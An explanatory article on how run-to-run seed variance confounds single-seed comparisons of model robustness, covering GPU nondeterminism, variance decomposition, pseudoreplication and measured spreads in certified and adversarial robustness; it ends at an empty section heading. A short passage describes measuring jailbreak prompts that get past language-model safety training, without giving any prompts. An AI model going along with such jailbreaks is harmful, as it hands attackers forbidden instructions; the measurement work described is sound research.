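# Single-seed robustness studies: how variation between training runs confounds the effects of architecture and training

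## What does a training seed change, and how is robustness measured?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on example data. A network is robust if it behaves as intended even when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Such an input might be a photograph with a few imperceptible pixel changes, or a request phrased to get past a chatbot's safety training. Researchers measure robustness by attacking trained models and recording how often the attacks succeed. Many studies compare configurations, where a configuration is everything the experimenter chose for a model: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the training method, and hyperparameters such as the size of each training step. Often the experimenter trains only one model per configuration, known as a single-seed design, and attributes any difference in scores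 to the configuration.

Training involves chance, however. A training run is one execution of a training program from start to finish. Two runs of the same configuration yield different models, which usually score differently. The variance of a score between such runs is the seed variance. How much it matters for a comparison depends on its source and on what the score measures.

### Where chance enters a training run

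In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The training program first fills the network's 14 layers with random initial weights. It then shuffles the training images and splits them into batches of 512, about 98 per pass. For each batch, it computes which small changes to the weights would reduce the error and makes them. It also crops each image at random and sometimes flips it left to right, so the images vary between passes (data augmentation). It makes 500 passes, reshuffling after each one. Many other networks add dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at every step.

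Arithmetic is another source of variation. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from one execution to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two software features that add to this variation: automatic selection among several algorithms for the same operation, and atomic operations, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

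Engineers can remove such variation on one machine without removing it between machines. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language-model training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic computation returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same software environment. Bitwise reproducibility also requires exactly that result on a different GPU model or an ordinary processor.

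### What a seed number means

Initial weights, data order, augmentation and dropout all depend on a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the training seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, but it doesn't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which is another source of variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen could eliminate this variation, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%.

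The code determines which random choices a seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, used the seed for the initial weights and dropout but not for shuffling the data. All three seeds for each configuration therefore gave the same data order, so the spread between runs doesn't include any variation due to data order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tunes an existing language model, and its seed sets the data order and the initial values of a small set of added weights. The rest of the model starts out identical in every run.

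A seed thus identifies one of the many draws that a given program could make, but the same seed does not give two architectures equivalent draws. Suppose the first layer of network A has 1,000 weights, the first layer of network B has 1,200, and both programs start from seed 42. The 1,001st number in the sequence becomes the first weight of A's second layer but another first-layer weight in B, and later numbers also play different roles in the two networks. An experimenter can use a separate generator to give both networks the same data order, but that order then acts on different weights. A draw that is lucky for A may not be lucky for B, so using seed 42 for both does not remove luck from the comparison.

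Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%, but such extremes were rare, and most seeds fell close to the average. In a longer version of the training with 500 seeds, results near 90.5% were about as common as results near 91.0%, so two ordinary seeds could still differ by half a point.

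A shared seed can produce a convincing trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the entrants trained all their submitted models with seed 42, on training sets of different sizes. The score (lower is better) improved steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, a difference of fourteen test items. When they retrained with new seeds, the average scores for the different sizes were within one test item of each other.

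### Runs that diverge with the seed fixed

To compare the sources of randomness, Summers and Dinneen varied one at a time, held the others constant, and trained 100 models for each source. Test accuracy was about 90% in this configuration, and they recorded how much it varied between models, as well as the share of test images on which two models gave different answers.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two models disagree |
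|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The rows are nearly alike, and the effects of the sources do not add together. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training. A small difference in the weights slightly changes the next step, and the gap grows with each step until the two models are about as far apart as two independent runs. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, accuracy was 0.18 points apart after the first pass and 10.42 points apart after the third. By the end, both models were near 90% again, but they were different models. In networks without a hidden layer, a one-bit change altered none of the test predictions.

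Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, extended the comparison to more hardware and to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. With every seed fixed and only GPU noise left, the accuracy of a 50-layer network averaged 76.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Two such models still disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, compared with 14.89% when the seeds varied and the GPU noise was removed. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy on the most variable class had a standard deviation up to 23 times that of overall accuracy. On Google's TPU chips, which execute operations in a fixed order, accuracy did not vary at all when the seeds were fixed.

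Forcing a GPU to be deterministic can make it much slower. In the measurements of Zhuang and colleagues, the time for the same work ranged from 101% of normal for one common network to 746% for a small network with large filters on an older GPU. Engineers have since made far larger systems deterministic, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the software that trains the language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. Determinism lets an engineer repeat a run exactly, which helps in finding errors, but it doesn't show how other runs of the same configuration would have turned out.

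These studies of 2021 and 2022 mostly used image classifiers that are small by present standards. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) later examined when in training the sensitivity arises. They removed all noise from training, copied a network at different points in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical data. They then checked whether the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, a sign that the copies had reached separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause such a rise, but changes of the same size had much less effect once 0.5% of training had passed.

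This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's earlier finding that the start of training was not especially sensitive, since accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes. The discrepancy may arise because they added new randomness at every step after that point, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights slightly once and then kept everything identical. One small, late change may have little effect on a network, even if thousands of them together make it drift. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread of accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues examined the path between two sets of weights.

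Language models show the same pattern, but how strongly depends on the architecture. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small mixture-of-experts models, which route each word fragment to a few of many sub-networks. Xin kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the work was divided among parallel processes. The final loss, the average error in predicting the next fragment, ranged from 4.576 to 4.610 across these layouts and from 4.582 to 4.626 across four new seeds. By the end of training, predictions differed about 80% as much between layouts as between seeds. Xin traced the start of the divergence to near-ties in routing, where a rounding difference sends a fragment to another sub-network. A conventional model of similar active size reached only 12% of the seed-level difference in 32-bit arithmetic and 58% in 16-bit. Runs that share a seed can therefore differ less than runs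 with different seeds, depending on the architecture. The experiments cover only a short training run and models of at most 117 million parameters.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 76.8-million-parameter language model by about 10⁻⁵ at a sensitive moment in training. After 200 more steps, the model's top prediction had changed in 35.7% of cases. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 56.0% because as many answers became correct as became incorrect. Making the same change to the weights 2,000 steps later altered none of these answers. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, only 2.3% of top predictions changed. However, Liu and colleagues continued training an existing model in that experiment, so the figure does not cover the early phase, in which other experiments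 found the greatest sensitivity.

Randomness in late stages of training can also affect results. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examines whether language models report their own failures after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they learn from rewards. Even with a fixed seed, changing how each batch was split for computation could lead to large differences in behaviour. Runs that were identical up to step 150 also diverged when only the randomness of the model's later attempts differed.

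### Four measures of robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For images, the size of the alteration usually has a limit, epsilon (ε). A common limit lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8, which gives ε = 8/255. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack finds alterations within the limit that make it misclassify 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then 50%. A stronger attack might find more, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value at that ε.

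Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a verifier, a program that analyzes the network's computations, proves that no perturbation of size ε changes the output. If the verifier succeeds for 380 of the same 1,000 images, certified robustness at ε is 38%. If the model also classifies those 380 correctly, its robust accuracy is at least 38%. The other 120 images that survived the attack are undecided, because the attack found no harmful perturbation and the verifier could not rule one out.

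For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Jailbreak prompts, for example, are requests worded to get around safety training. If 30 of 200 such prompts obtain the forbidden instructions, the rate is 15%. Some studies count refusals instead. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 answers to each prompt and used another model, the judge, to label the refusals. If 5 of a prompt's 20 answers are not refusals, its non-refusal rate is 0.25. The judge's labelling errors can distort this rate. The judge put the average at 0.528 on jailbreak prompts, and an audit of its labels lowered this to 0.278. A non-refusal may also contain nothing useful to an attacker.

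In games, researchers measure robustness by an adversary's win rate. They freeze a game-playing program and train an opponent to exploit its weaknesses. If the opponent wins 70 of 100 games, its win rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from playing only 100 games. A lower win rate means a more robust program, just as a lower attack success rate means a more robust language model. For robust accuracy and certified robustness, higher figures are better.

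### Three kinds of repetition

Results reported "over five seeds" can come from different kinds of repetition, but only retraining the model, with new initial weights or a new data order, reveals seed variance. Language models can be retrained from either of two stages. Changing the pretraining seed means repeating the long initial training on text, while changing only the post-training seed means repeating just the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

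The experimenter may instead have kept the same model and rerun only the attack. Many image attacks start from a random change within the permitted range and can end at a different change each time. In games, the adversary is usually a trained network with its own training seed, so five adversaries trained against one program are five attacks on a single training run of the defender.

Resampling draws another answer from the same model to the same attack prompt. A language model normally picks each next word fragment at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply with it a minute later. Chang and colleagues resampled in this way, collecting 20 answers per prompt from each of 150 separately post-trained models. These models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two post-training seeds per pretrained model.

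Rerunning an attack five times on one model, with 20 answers to each prompt each time, therefore gives 100 answers per prompt from a single training run. Collecting more answers estimates that model's score more precisely but doesn't show how much scores vary between seeds. The usual error bar doesn't show this either, because it reflects only the finite number of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the benchmark was fixed and the model always chose its most probable next token, so only training could change the score between runs. The variation from training was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

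## Why can one model per configuration not separate the seed from the architecture?

Suppose an experimenter trains one model with architecture A and one with architecture B, attacks both, and finds that A has the higher robust accuracy. The architecture may be better, the run may have been lucky, or the test images may have happened to suit that model. To keep these possibilities apart, statisticians write each score as a sum of four terms:

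score = overall mean + configuration effect + run effect + measurement error

The overall mean is the average over all the configurations. The configuration effect is how far a configuration's average is from that mean, and researchers compare designs to estimate this effect. The run effect is how far a run is from its configuration's average, and its variance is the seed variance. Measurement error arises because the test uses a limited number of inputs.

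Say the overall mean is 50% and A scores 51.5%, and ignore measurement error for now. A's configuration could average 51.5% and have had an ordinary run, or it could average 49.5% and have had a run that came out 2 points high. The score depends only on the sum of the configuration effect and the run effect, so we can estimate that sum but not the two effects separately. Testing more architectures doesn't help, because each one adds one score and two unknowns. The spread of the scores then reflects the variance between configurations plus the seed variance, in unknown proportions.

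With a second run of A, the experimenter can subtract one score from the other. Both runs have the same configuration effect, so it cancels, leaving only run effects and measurement error. A later section explains how to estimate variance components, starting from such differences. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare a network with memory to one without. The study trains both on the same 30 seeds, tests every run repeatedly on a set of maps, and includes separate terms for seed, map and evaluation noise. It can therefore calculate how much of the spread between runs is due to evaluation noise alone.

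### Why more test inputs do not help

Suppose the two models score 51.5% and 50.0% on 10,000 images. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5 points here. For the difference between two such shares it is √2 times as large, about 0.7 points. The gap of 1.5 points is then 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, and the experimenter would report a significant difference. (This treats the two models' errors as independent. Models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the standard error smaller and the gap look more convincing still.)

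If the run effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, each score has a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of 2.5 and a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap is less than one standard error, and two runs of a single configuration would often differ by as much.

A larger test set reduces the 0.5 and leaves the 1 untouched:

| Test images | Gap in standard errors, test sampling only | Gap in standard errors, with run effects | Equal configurations that appear to differ |
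|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 6.7 | 1.05 | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 1.06 | 92% |

The last column assumes that both configurations have exactly the same average and that the experimenter uses the usual 5% significance test, accounting only for test-sampling error. With a million images, the significance test nearly always finds a difference. The two models do differ, and a larger test set measures that difference more precisely, but it doesn't help show whether the seed or the architecture caused it.

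An experimenter who knew the seed variance could allow for it. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable and gives the smallest difference between scores that counts as evidence. That difference is about 2.3 points with one run per configuration and a standard deviation of 1 point. A single-seed study cannot estimate that standard deviation, so the threshold must come from another source.

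The seed standard deviation in this calculation is the spread of the models' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of test images. The spread on one test set is larger, because each run also gets some images right or wrong by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated true differences from luck by training a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Jordan then calculated how often runs misclassified each image, and how much accuracy would vary if errors on different images occurred independently at those rates. This luck accounted for a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which left a true standard deviation between runs of only 0.033. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by 0.02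 points.

For the ordinary accuracy of a fully trained image classifier, then, more test images would remove most of the observed spread. This no longer holds when the test data differ from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on a set of sketches. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large, the true standard deviation was 2.08 points and the observed one was 2.24. These experiments did not include adversarial attacks, so the effect of the run on robust accuracy has to be measured separately. The distinction between true and observed spread matters little in the worked example. If the 1 point is the observed spread, which already includes some chance variation from the test images, the standard error is between 1.4 and 1.6 points, and the gap is still about one standard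 error.

Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the variation between checkpoints, the saved states of a model at different points in one run, also cannot replace the seed standard deviation. In Verma's experiments with language models, the seed standard deviation was about 5 points, roughly three times the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

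### The experimental unit

Ecologists have long debated the same problem. An experimental unit is whatever receives a treatment independently of the others, such as a pond or a plot of land. When comparing configurations, the unit is the training run, because each run is subject to new random variation. Results on the test images are repeated measurements of that unit. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) coined the term pseudoreplication for significance tests that rely on the wrong kind of variation, typically by treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units.

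Hurlbert describes an experiment to test whether maple leaves rot at different rates under 1 metre and 10 metres of lake water. The experimenter fills 16 bags with leaves, sinks eight at one spot at each depth, and weighs what remains after a month. A significant difference shows that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence about depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. The bags correspond to test images, the spots to training runs, and the depths to architectures.

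A second example shows that taking more measurements can make a false effect more likely. One half of a field holds 52 beetles per square metre and the other holds 50. The experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts the beetles in sample squares in each half. With 3 squares per half, a test at the 5% level finds a false effect 6% of the time. The rate rises to 16% with 30 squares and 88% with 300. If the experimenter instead divides the field into many small plots and chooses at random which to spray, the rate stays at 5% for any number of plots.

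Hurlbert advises reducing each unit to the mean of its measurements and testing those means. A single-seed comparison of two architectures then has only two numbers, which are not enough to estimate how much runs vary. Hurlbert quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that the main purpose of replication was to supply this estimate and that no other method could do so.

Hurlbert accepts that unreplicated treatments would be valid if the units started out identical and stayed so except for the treatment, but holds that this never happens in the field. Training two neural network architectures from the same seed does not meet this condition either, because they would still receive different random draws.

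A single-seed study can still be useful. Hurlbert accepts unreplicated experiments where repetition costs too much or where the experimenter expects a very large effect, and objects only to significance tests that give them false rigour. Of the 176 field experiments in Hurlbert's survey, 27% involved pseudoreplication, as did 48% of those that used significance tests. In a later reply to critics, Hurlbert added that valid tests exist for certain unreplicated experiments. With neural networks, an experimenter could use the standard deviation across seeds from repeated runs of a similar configuration, but the result would depend on the assumption that the two configurations vary equally.

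Some researchers reject the concept of pseudoreplication altogether. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the concern stems from misunderstandings of statistical independence, randomization and hypothesis testing. That dispute is about when a test is legitimate, and its outcome does not affect the argument from the additive model, because a single score cannot determine two unknowns whichever test is used.

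### How often single runs reverse the true order

A comparison fails most visibly when the worse configuration scores higher. How often this happens depends on two standard deviations, τ (tau) for the configuration effects and σ (sigma) for the run effects. We assume that both kinds of effect are independent and normally distributed, and that the test set is large enough to ignore measurement error.

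Suppose two randomly chosen configurations are each trained once. The true difference between them has standard deviation √2τ, and the difference between their run effects has standard deviation √2σ. If X and Y are these two differences divided by their standard deviations, the observed difference is √2(τX + σY). The observed order is reversed when this has the opposite sign to X.

Now plot X and Y as a point on a plane. Because they are independent standard normal variables, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. For positive X, a reversal requires Y to be below −(τ/σ)X. The points that satisfy this fill a wedge between the downward vertical axis and the line τX + σY = 0, and the angle of the wedge is arctan(σ/τ). Negative X gives an equal wedge on the opposite side. Together the wedges take up 2·arctan(σ/τ) of the full circle of 2π, so

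share of reversed comparisons = arctan(σ/τ)/π

| σ/τ | Reversed comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% |
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 35.2% |

As σ/τ grows, the share of reversed comparisons approaches 50%, which is chance. In the language models of Chang and colleagues, σ and τ were almost equal, and 23.4% of comparisons between single models reversed the order of two pretraining datasets, close to the predicted 25%.

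The formula averages over all pairs, but reversals are concentrated among the close ones. If σ is 1 point, single runs reverse a true gap of 3 points only about 2% of the time, but a gap of half a point 36% of the time. Observed gaps also tend to be larger than the true gaps. For a randomly chosen pair, the best estimate of the true gap is the observed gap multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), so when σ equals τ, variation between runs accounts for half of the observed gap on average.

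Single runs can be enough to compare architectures that differ widely. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 image-classification networks on CIFAR-10, each trained once, and then trained two of them 250 times each. The two networks' error rates had essentially no overlap. However, the study measured ordinary error rather than robustness, and two selected networks don't show how well single runs would rank the many pairs with closer error rates.

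Bouthillier and colleagues found that, across their case studies, the average published improvement was only about twice the standard deviation of a single result, counting variation from data sampling and tuning as well as from the seed. They then simulated comparisons that ran each algorithm once and accepted the new one if it beat the old one by at least that average improvement. These comparisons accepted about 10% of the new algorithms that were no better and rejected about 75% of those that were meaningfully better.

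### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Seed variation is noise that is as likely to favour A as B, and averaging over k runs shrinks its standard deviation from σ to σ/√k. Unequal tuning is a systematic confound that favours the same side in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose a team tries 200 hyperparameter settings for its new architecture but leaves the old one on its defaults, and the better settings are worth 1 point. If the team then trains each architecture 100 times with a seed standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points. Two equally good architectures would appear to differ by seven standard errors. The team would be right that the two configurations differ, but the difference would come from the hyperparameters rather than the architecture.

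Giving both sides the same tuning budget removes this advantage but leaves some luck, because the search for good settings is random. Experimenters usually search once and reuse the settings in every run, so all the runs share the luck of that search. In the analysis of Bouthillier and colleagues, the variance of the average over k runs is then V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV, where V is the variance of one score and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between runs. As k grows, this approaches ρV rather than zero. With ρ = 0.2, an unlimited number of seeds would be about as informative as five complete repetitions, each with its own search. When their experiments varied only the initial weights, as is common practice, unlimited runs were about as informative as two complete repetitions even on the task where this worked best. Repeating the search averages out its luck but does not correct for unequal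 tuning budgets.

How much an experimenter should vary also depends on what "a better architecture" means. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) distinguishes the best model an architecture can yield from the family of models it yields across all settings. If an experimenter is comparing families, runs that differ only in their seed are a small and biased sample. If they are comparing best models, the paper recommends choosing the seed by search, like any other hyperparameter. That advice fits unstable training better than the fully trained image classifiers in Jordan's study, where a seed that scored well on one set of images had hardly any advantage on others.

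The attack can also be a systematic confound in a robustness study. If it works poorly against one architecture for technical reasons, every run of that architecture looks more robust than it is. Retraining the model a hundred times would reproduce this false advantage, and only a better attack would reveal it.

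## How much does the robustness of image classifiers vary between seeds?

The ordinary accuracy of an image classifier varies little between seeds. In the longer version of Picard's CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard deviation was 0.20 points. The spread stopped shrinking once accuracy had levelled off, so training for even longer would probably not have removed it. Picard also retrained three networks on ImageNet, with 50 seeds each, and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points. Those runs started from pretrained weights and only the last layer was new, so they probably understate the variation in training from scratch. The variation in robustness ranges from about this small to hundreds of times larger.

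### Certified robustness after ordinary training

The largest spread comes from Le and Cao (2026), *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, which were published by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and shrunk to the same format. All twenty were four-layer ResNets, which have shortcut connections that skip over some layers. Within each dataset, only the seed differed. They used ordinary training, which penalizes errors only on the unperturbed training images. Each run stopped once its accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars frost.

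Le and Cao then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on every network, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The verifier computes limits on the network's possible outputs and, where these are too loose for a proof, splits the problem into smaller cases. It won the annual competition for verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per proof, because few successful proofs in the 2025 competition had taken longer.

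| Dataset | ε | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation across ten seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

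Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost. Certified robustness differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst MNIST networks, although their accuracy was almost the same.

With only 100 images, some of this spread could be due to chance on individual images. If each image's result varied independently between runs, the standard deviation would be at most about 5 points. The MNIST figures are four to six times that, so those networks did differ in robustness. On Mars frost, five of the six standard deviations are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which chance could mostly explain. Only the sixth, 11.8 points at the largest ε, is clearly too large for that. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

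### The comparison with eleven published gains

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the gains claimed in eleven papers from 2019 to 2026 that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. All eleven gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. Le and Cao concluded that the published improvements are unconvincing without confidence intervals.

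They used a chi-square test to check whether the true standard deviation might be smaller than the gains. The test statistic is the observed variance times the number of runs minus one, divided by the hypothesized variance. Mars frost had an observed standard deviation of 11.8 points over 10 runs, so for a hypothesized standard deviation of 8.5 points the statistic is 9 × 11.8² / 8.5², or about 17.3. If the true standard deviation were 8.5 points, a value at least that large would occur about 4.6% of the time.

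| Dataset | Observed standard deviation | Gain to exceed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.9 | 9.85 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| MNIST | 20.5 | 8.5 | about 0 |
| Mars frost | 11.8 | 9.85 | 0.171 |
| Mars frost | 11.8 | 8.5 | 0.0456 |

The MNIST result is beyond doubt, but the Mars result is weak because Le and Cao tested the largest of six standard deviations, and picking the largest makes a low p-value more likely. At the other five values of ε, the standard deviation was at most 6.3 points, less than the gains in five of the eleven papers.

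If the MNIST spread applied to the surveyed methods, the comparison would understate the effect of the seed, because the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 28.9, or about 41 points, at ε = 0.007. Whether the spread applies depends on why it is so large.

### Why robustness can vary more than accuracy

Ordinary training only constrains what a network does on the training images. Suppose that inputs lie on a line, with an example of one class at 0 and an example of the other at 1. A boundary at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 classifies both correctly. The margin of an input is the largest perturbation that leaves its classification unchanged, so the example at 0 could have a margin of 0.1 in one run and 0.9 in another, with the same accuracy in both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2022) describes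 a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently on other data. Margins are an example, because test accuracy gives little information about them.

Scoring robustness at a fixed perturbation size can then turn small differences in margins into large differences in scores. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues define the critical ε of an input as the largest perturbation size at which the network provably still classifies it correctly. Certified robustness at a fixed ε counts the inputs whose critical ε is at least that large. It does not measure how far each input's critical ε is from that threshold.

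The following margins are invented. Both runs classify all five inputs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

| Input | Margin in run 1 | Margin in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0061 | 0.0058 |
| B | 0.0071 | 0.0067 |
| C | 0.0072 | 0.0068 |
| D | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| E | 0.0090 | 0.0085 |
| **Robustness at ε = 0.005** | 100% | 100% |
| **Robustness at ε = 0.007** | 80% | 20% |
| **Robustness at ε = 0.008** | 20% | 20% |

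The margins in run 2 are on average about 6% smaller than in run 1. At ε = 0.007, run 2 is robust on three fewer of the five inputs, because the margins of B, C and D are just above the threshold in run 1 and just below it in run 2. At ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.008, the difference in margins doesn't change the score.

For this to happen with 100 inputs rather than five, many margins must shrink or grow together in the same run. If they moved independently, gains on some inputs would offset losses on others, and the spread would stay within the 5 points of luck mentioned above. In the MNIST networks the margins did move together, since the runs that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. Bosman and colleagues found a related pattern across 12 MNIST networks, where an image with a large critical ε in one network tended to have a large one in the others. In some cases, though,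 one network tolerated a much larger perturbation of the same image than another. Their networks differed in more than the seed, so these exceptions don't show how much changing the seed alone can affect robustness.

Le and Cao's averages allow a rough estimate of how much the margins varied. On MNIST, mean certified robustness fell by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. If the curves for different runs differ only by a shift left or right, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.001, which is 14% of ε. On Mars frost, the mean fell by about 7 points per 0.0001 around ε = 0.0007, so a standard deviation of 6.3 points corresponds to a shift of about 13%, or perhaps as little as 8% if chance differences on individual images are excluded. Relative to ε, the margins may therefore have varied by similar amounts in the two datasets.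 The scores varied much more on MNIST because certified robustness fell more steeply there.

Le and Cao measured the critical ε only indirectly, through proofs that had to finish within five minutes. A network that is hard to verify scores low even if it is robust, so some of the spread may come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify. The verifier's own randomness is a less likely cause. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test of verifiers, ran α,β-CROWN on two small networks with different verifier seeds. The results for one network were the same for all inputs, while for the other the seed slightly changed how often the verifier found a harmful perturbation.

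Le and Cao report that certified robustness on MNIST varied 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy, but their stopping rule affects this comparison. They ended each run when its test accuracy reached a threshold, which kept accuracy nearly equal between runs but did not constrain certified robustness in the same way. The rule may also have ended runs after different numbers of passes through the data. If margins change as training continues, some of the spread in certified robustness comes from these differences in training length. Studies that train every network for a fixed number of passes would not have this source of variation.

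### The spread after adversarial training

Methods that train for robustness constrain the margins directly. In the example with two points on a line, suppose the network must also correctly classify every input within 0.4 of each point. The boundary then has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its position can still vary between runs, but both points have a margin of at least 0.4 in every run, so robustness at ε = 0.4 doesn't vary. Real networks don't satisfy the constraint for every image, so some variation remains.

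Adversarial training is meant to enforce this constraint. At each training step, the program looks for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the perturbed image. Single-step methods save time by computing the perturbation in one attack step rather than several. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four such methods on CIFAR-10, with three seeds each, using a large network, WRN-28-10. It measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that is itself somewhat random. The results at ε = 2/255 were as follows, with the spread across seeds after the ± sign.

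| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.81 ± 0.07 | 74.72 ± 0.37 |
| RS-FGSM | 90.64 ± 0.12 | 71.47 ± 0.44 |
| N-FGSM | 89.27 ± 0.21 | 73.14 ± 0.68 |
| lᵖ-FGSM | 89.02 ± 0.41 | 76.14 ± 0.62 |

Robust accuracy varied 1.5 to 5 times as much as ordinary accuracy across the four methods, but the spread was still well under 1 point. Three runs are too few to estimate a single method's spread precisely, but pooling the four methods gives a standard deviation of about 0.54 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.0. Part of this variation is chance on individual images. If the attack covered all 10,000 test images, chance could account for up to 0.44 points, so the true differences between runs may be smaller. These figures apply to successful training at a small ε, since at larger values some single-step methods can suddenly lose nearly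 all their robustness.

The spread was similar for networks trained against sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them by a large amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) trained networks with four methods, using three seeds for each, and measured robust accuracy with a sparse version of AutoAttack. The methods' average accuracies ranged from 61.2% to 65.5%, and their standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.7 points. The paper concluded that variation between seeds did not outweigh the gains from its methods. Neither experiment covers the common form of adversarial training, which computes each perturbation in several steps and allows small changes to every pixel. The spread could be different for that form.

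### The spread after certified training

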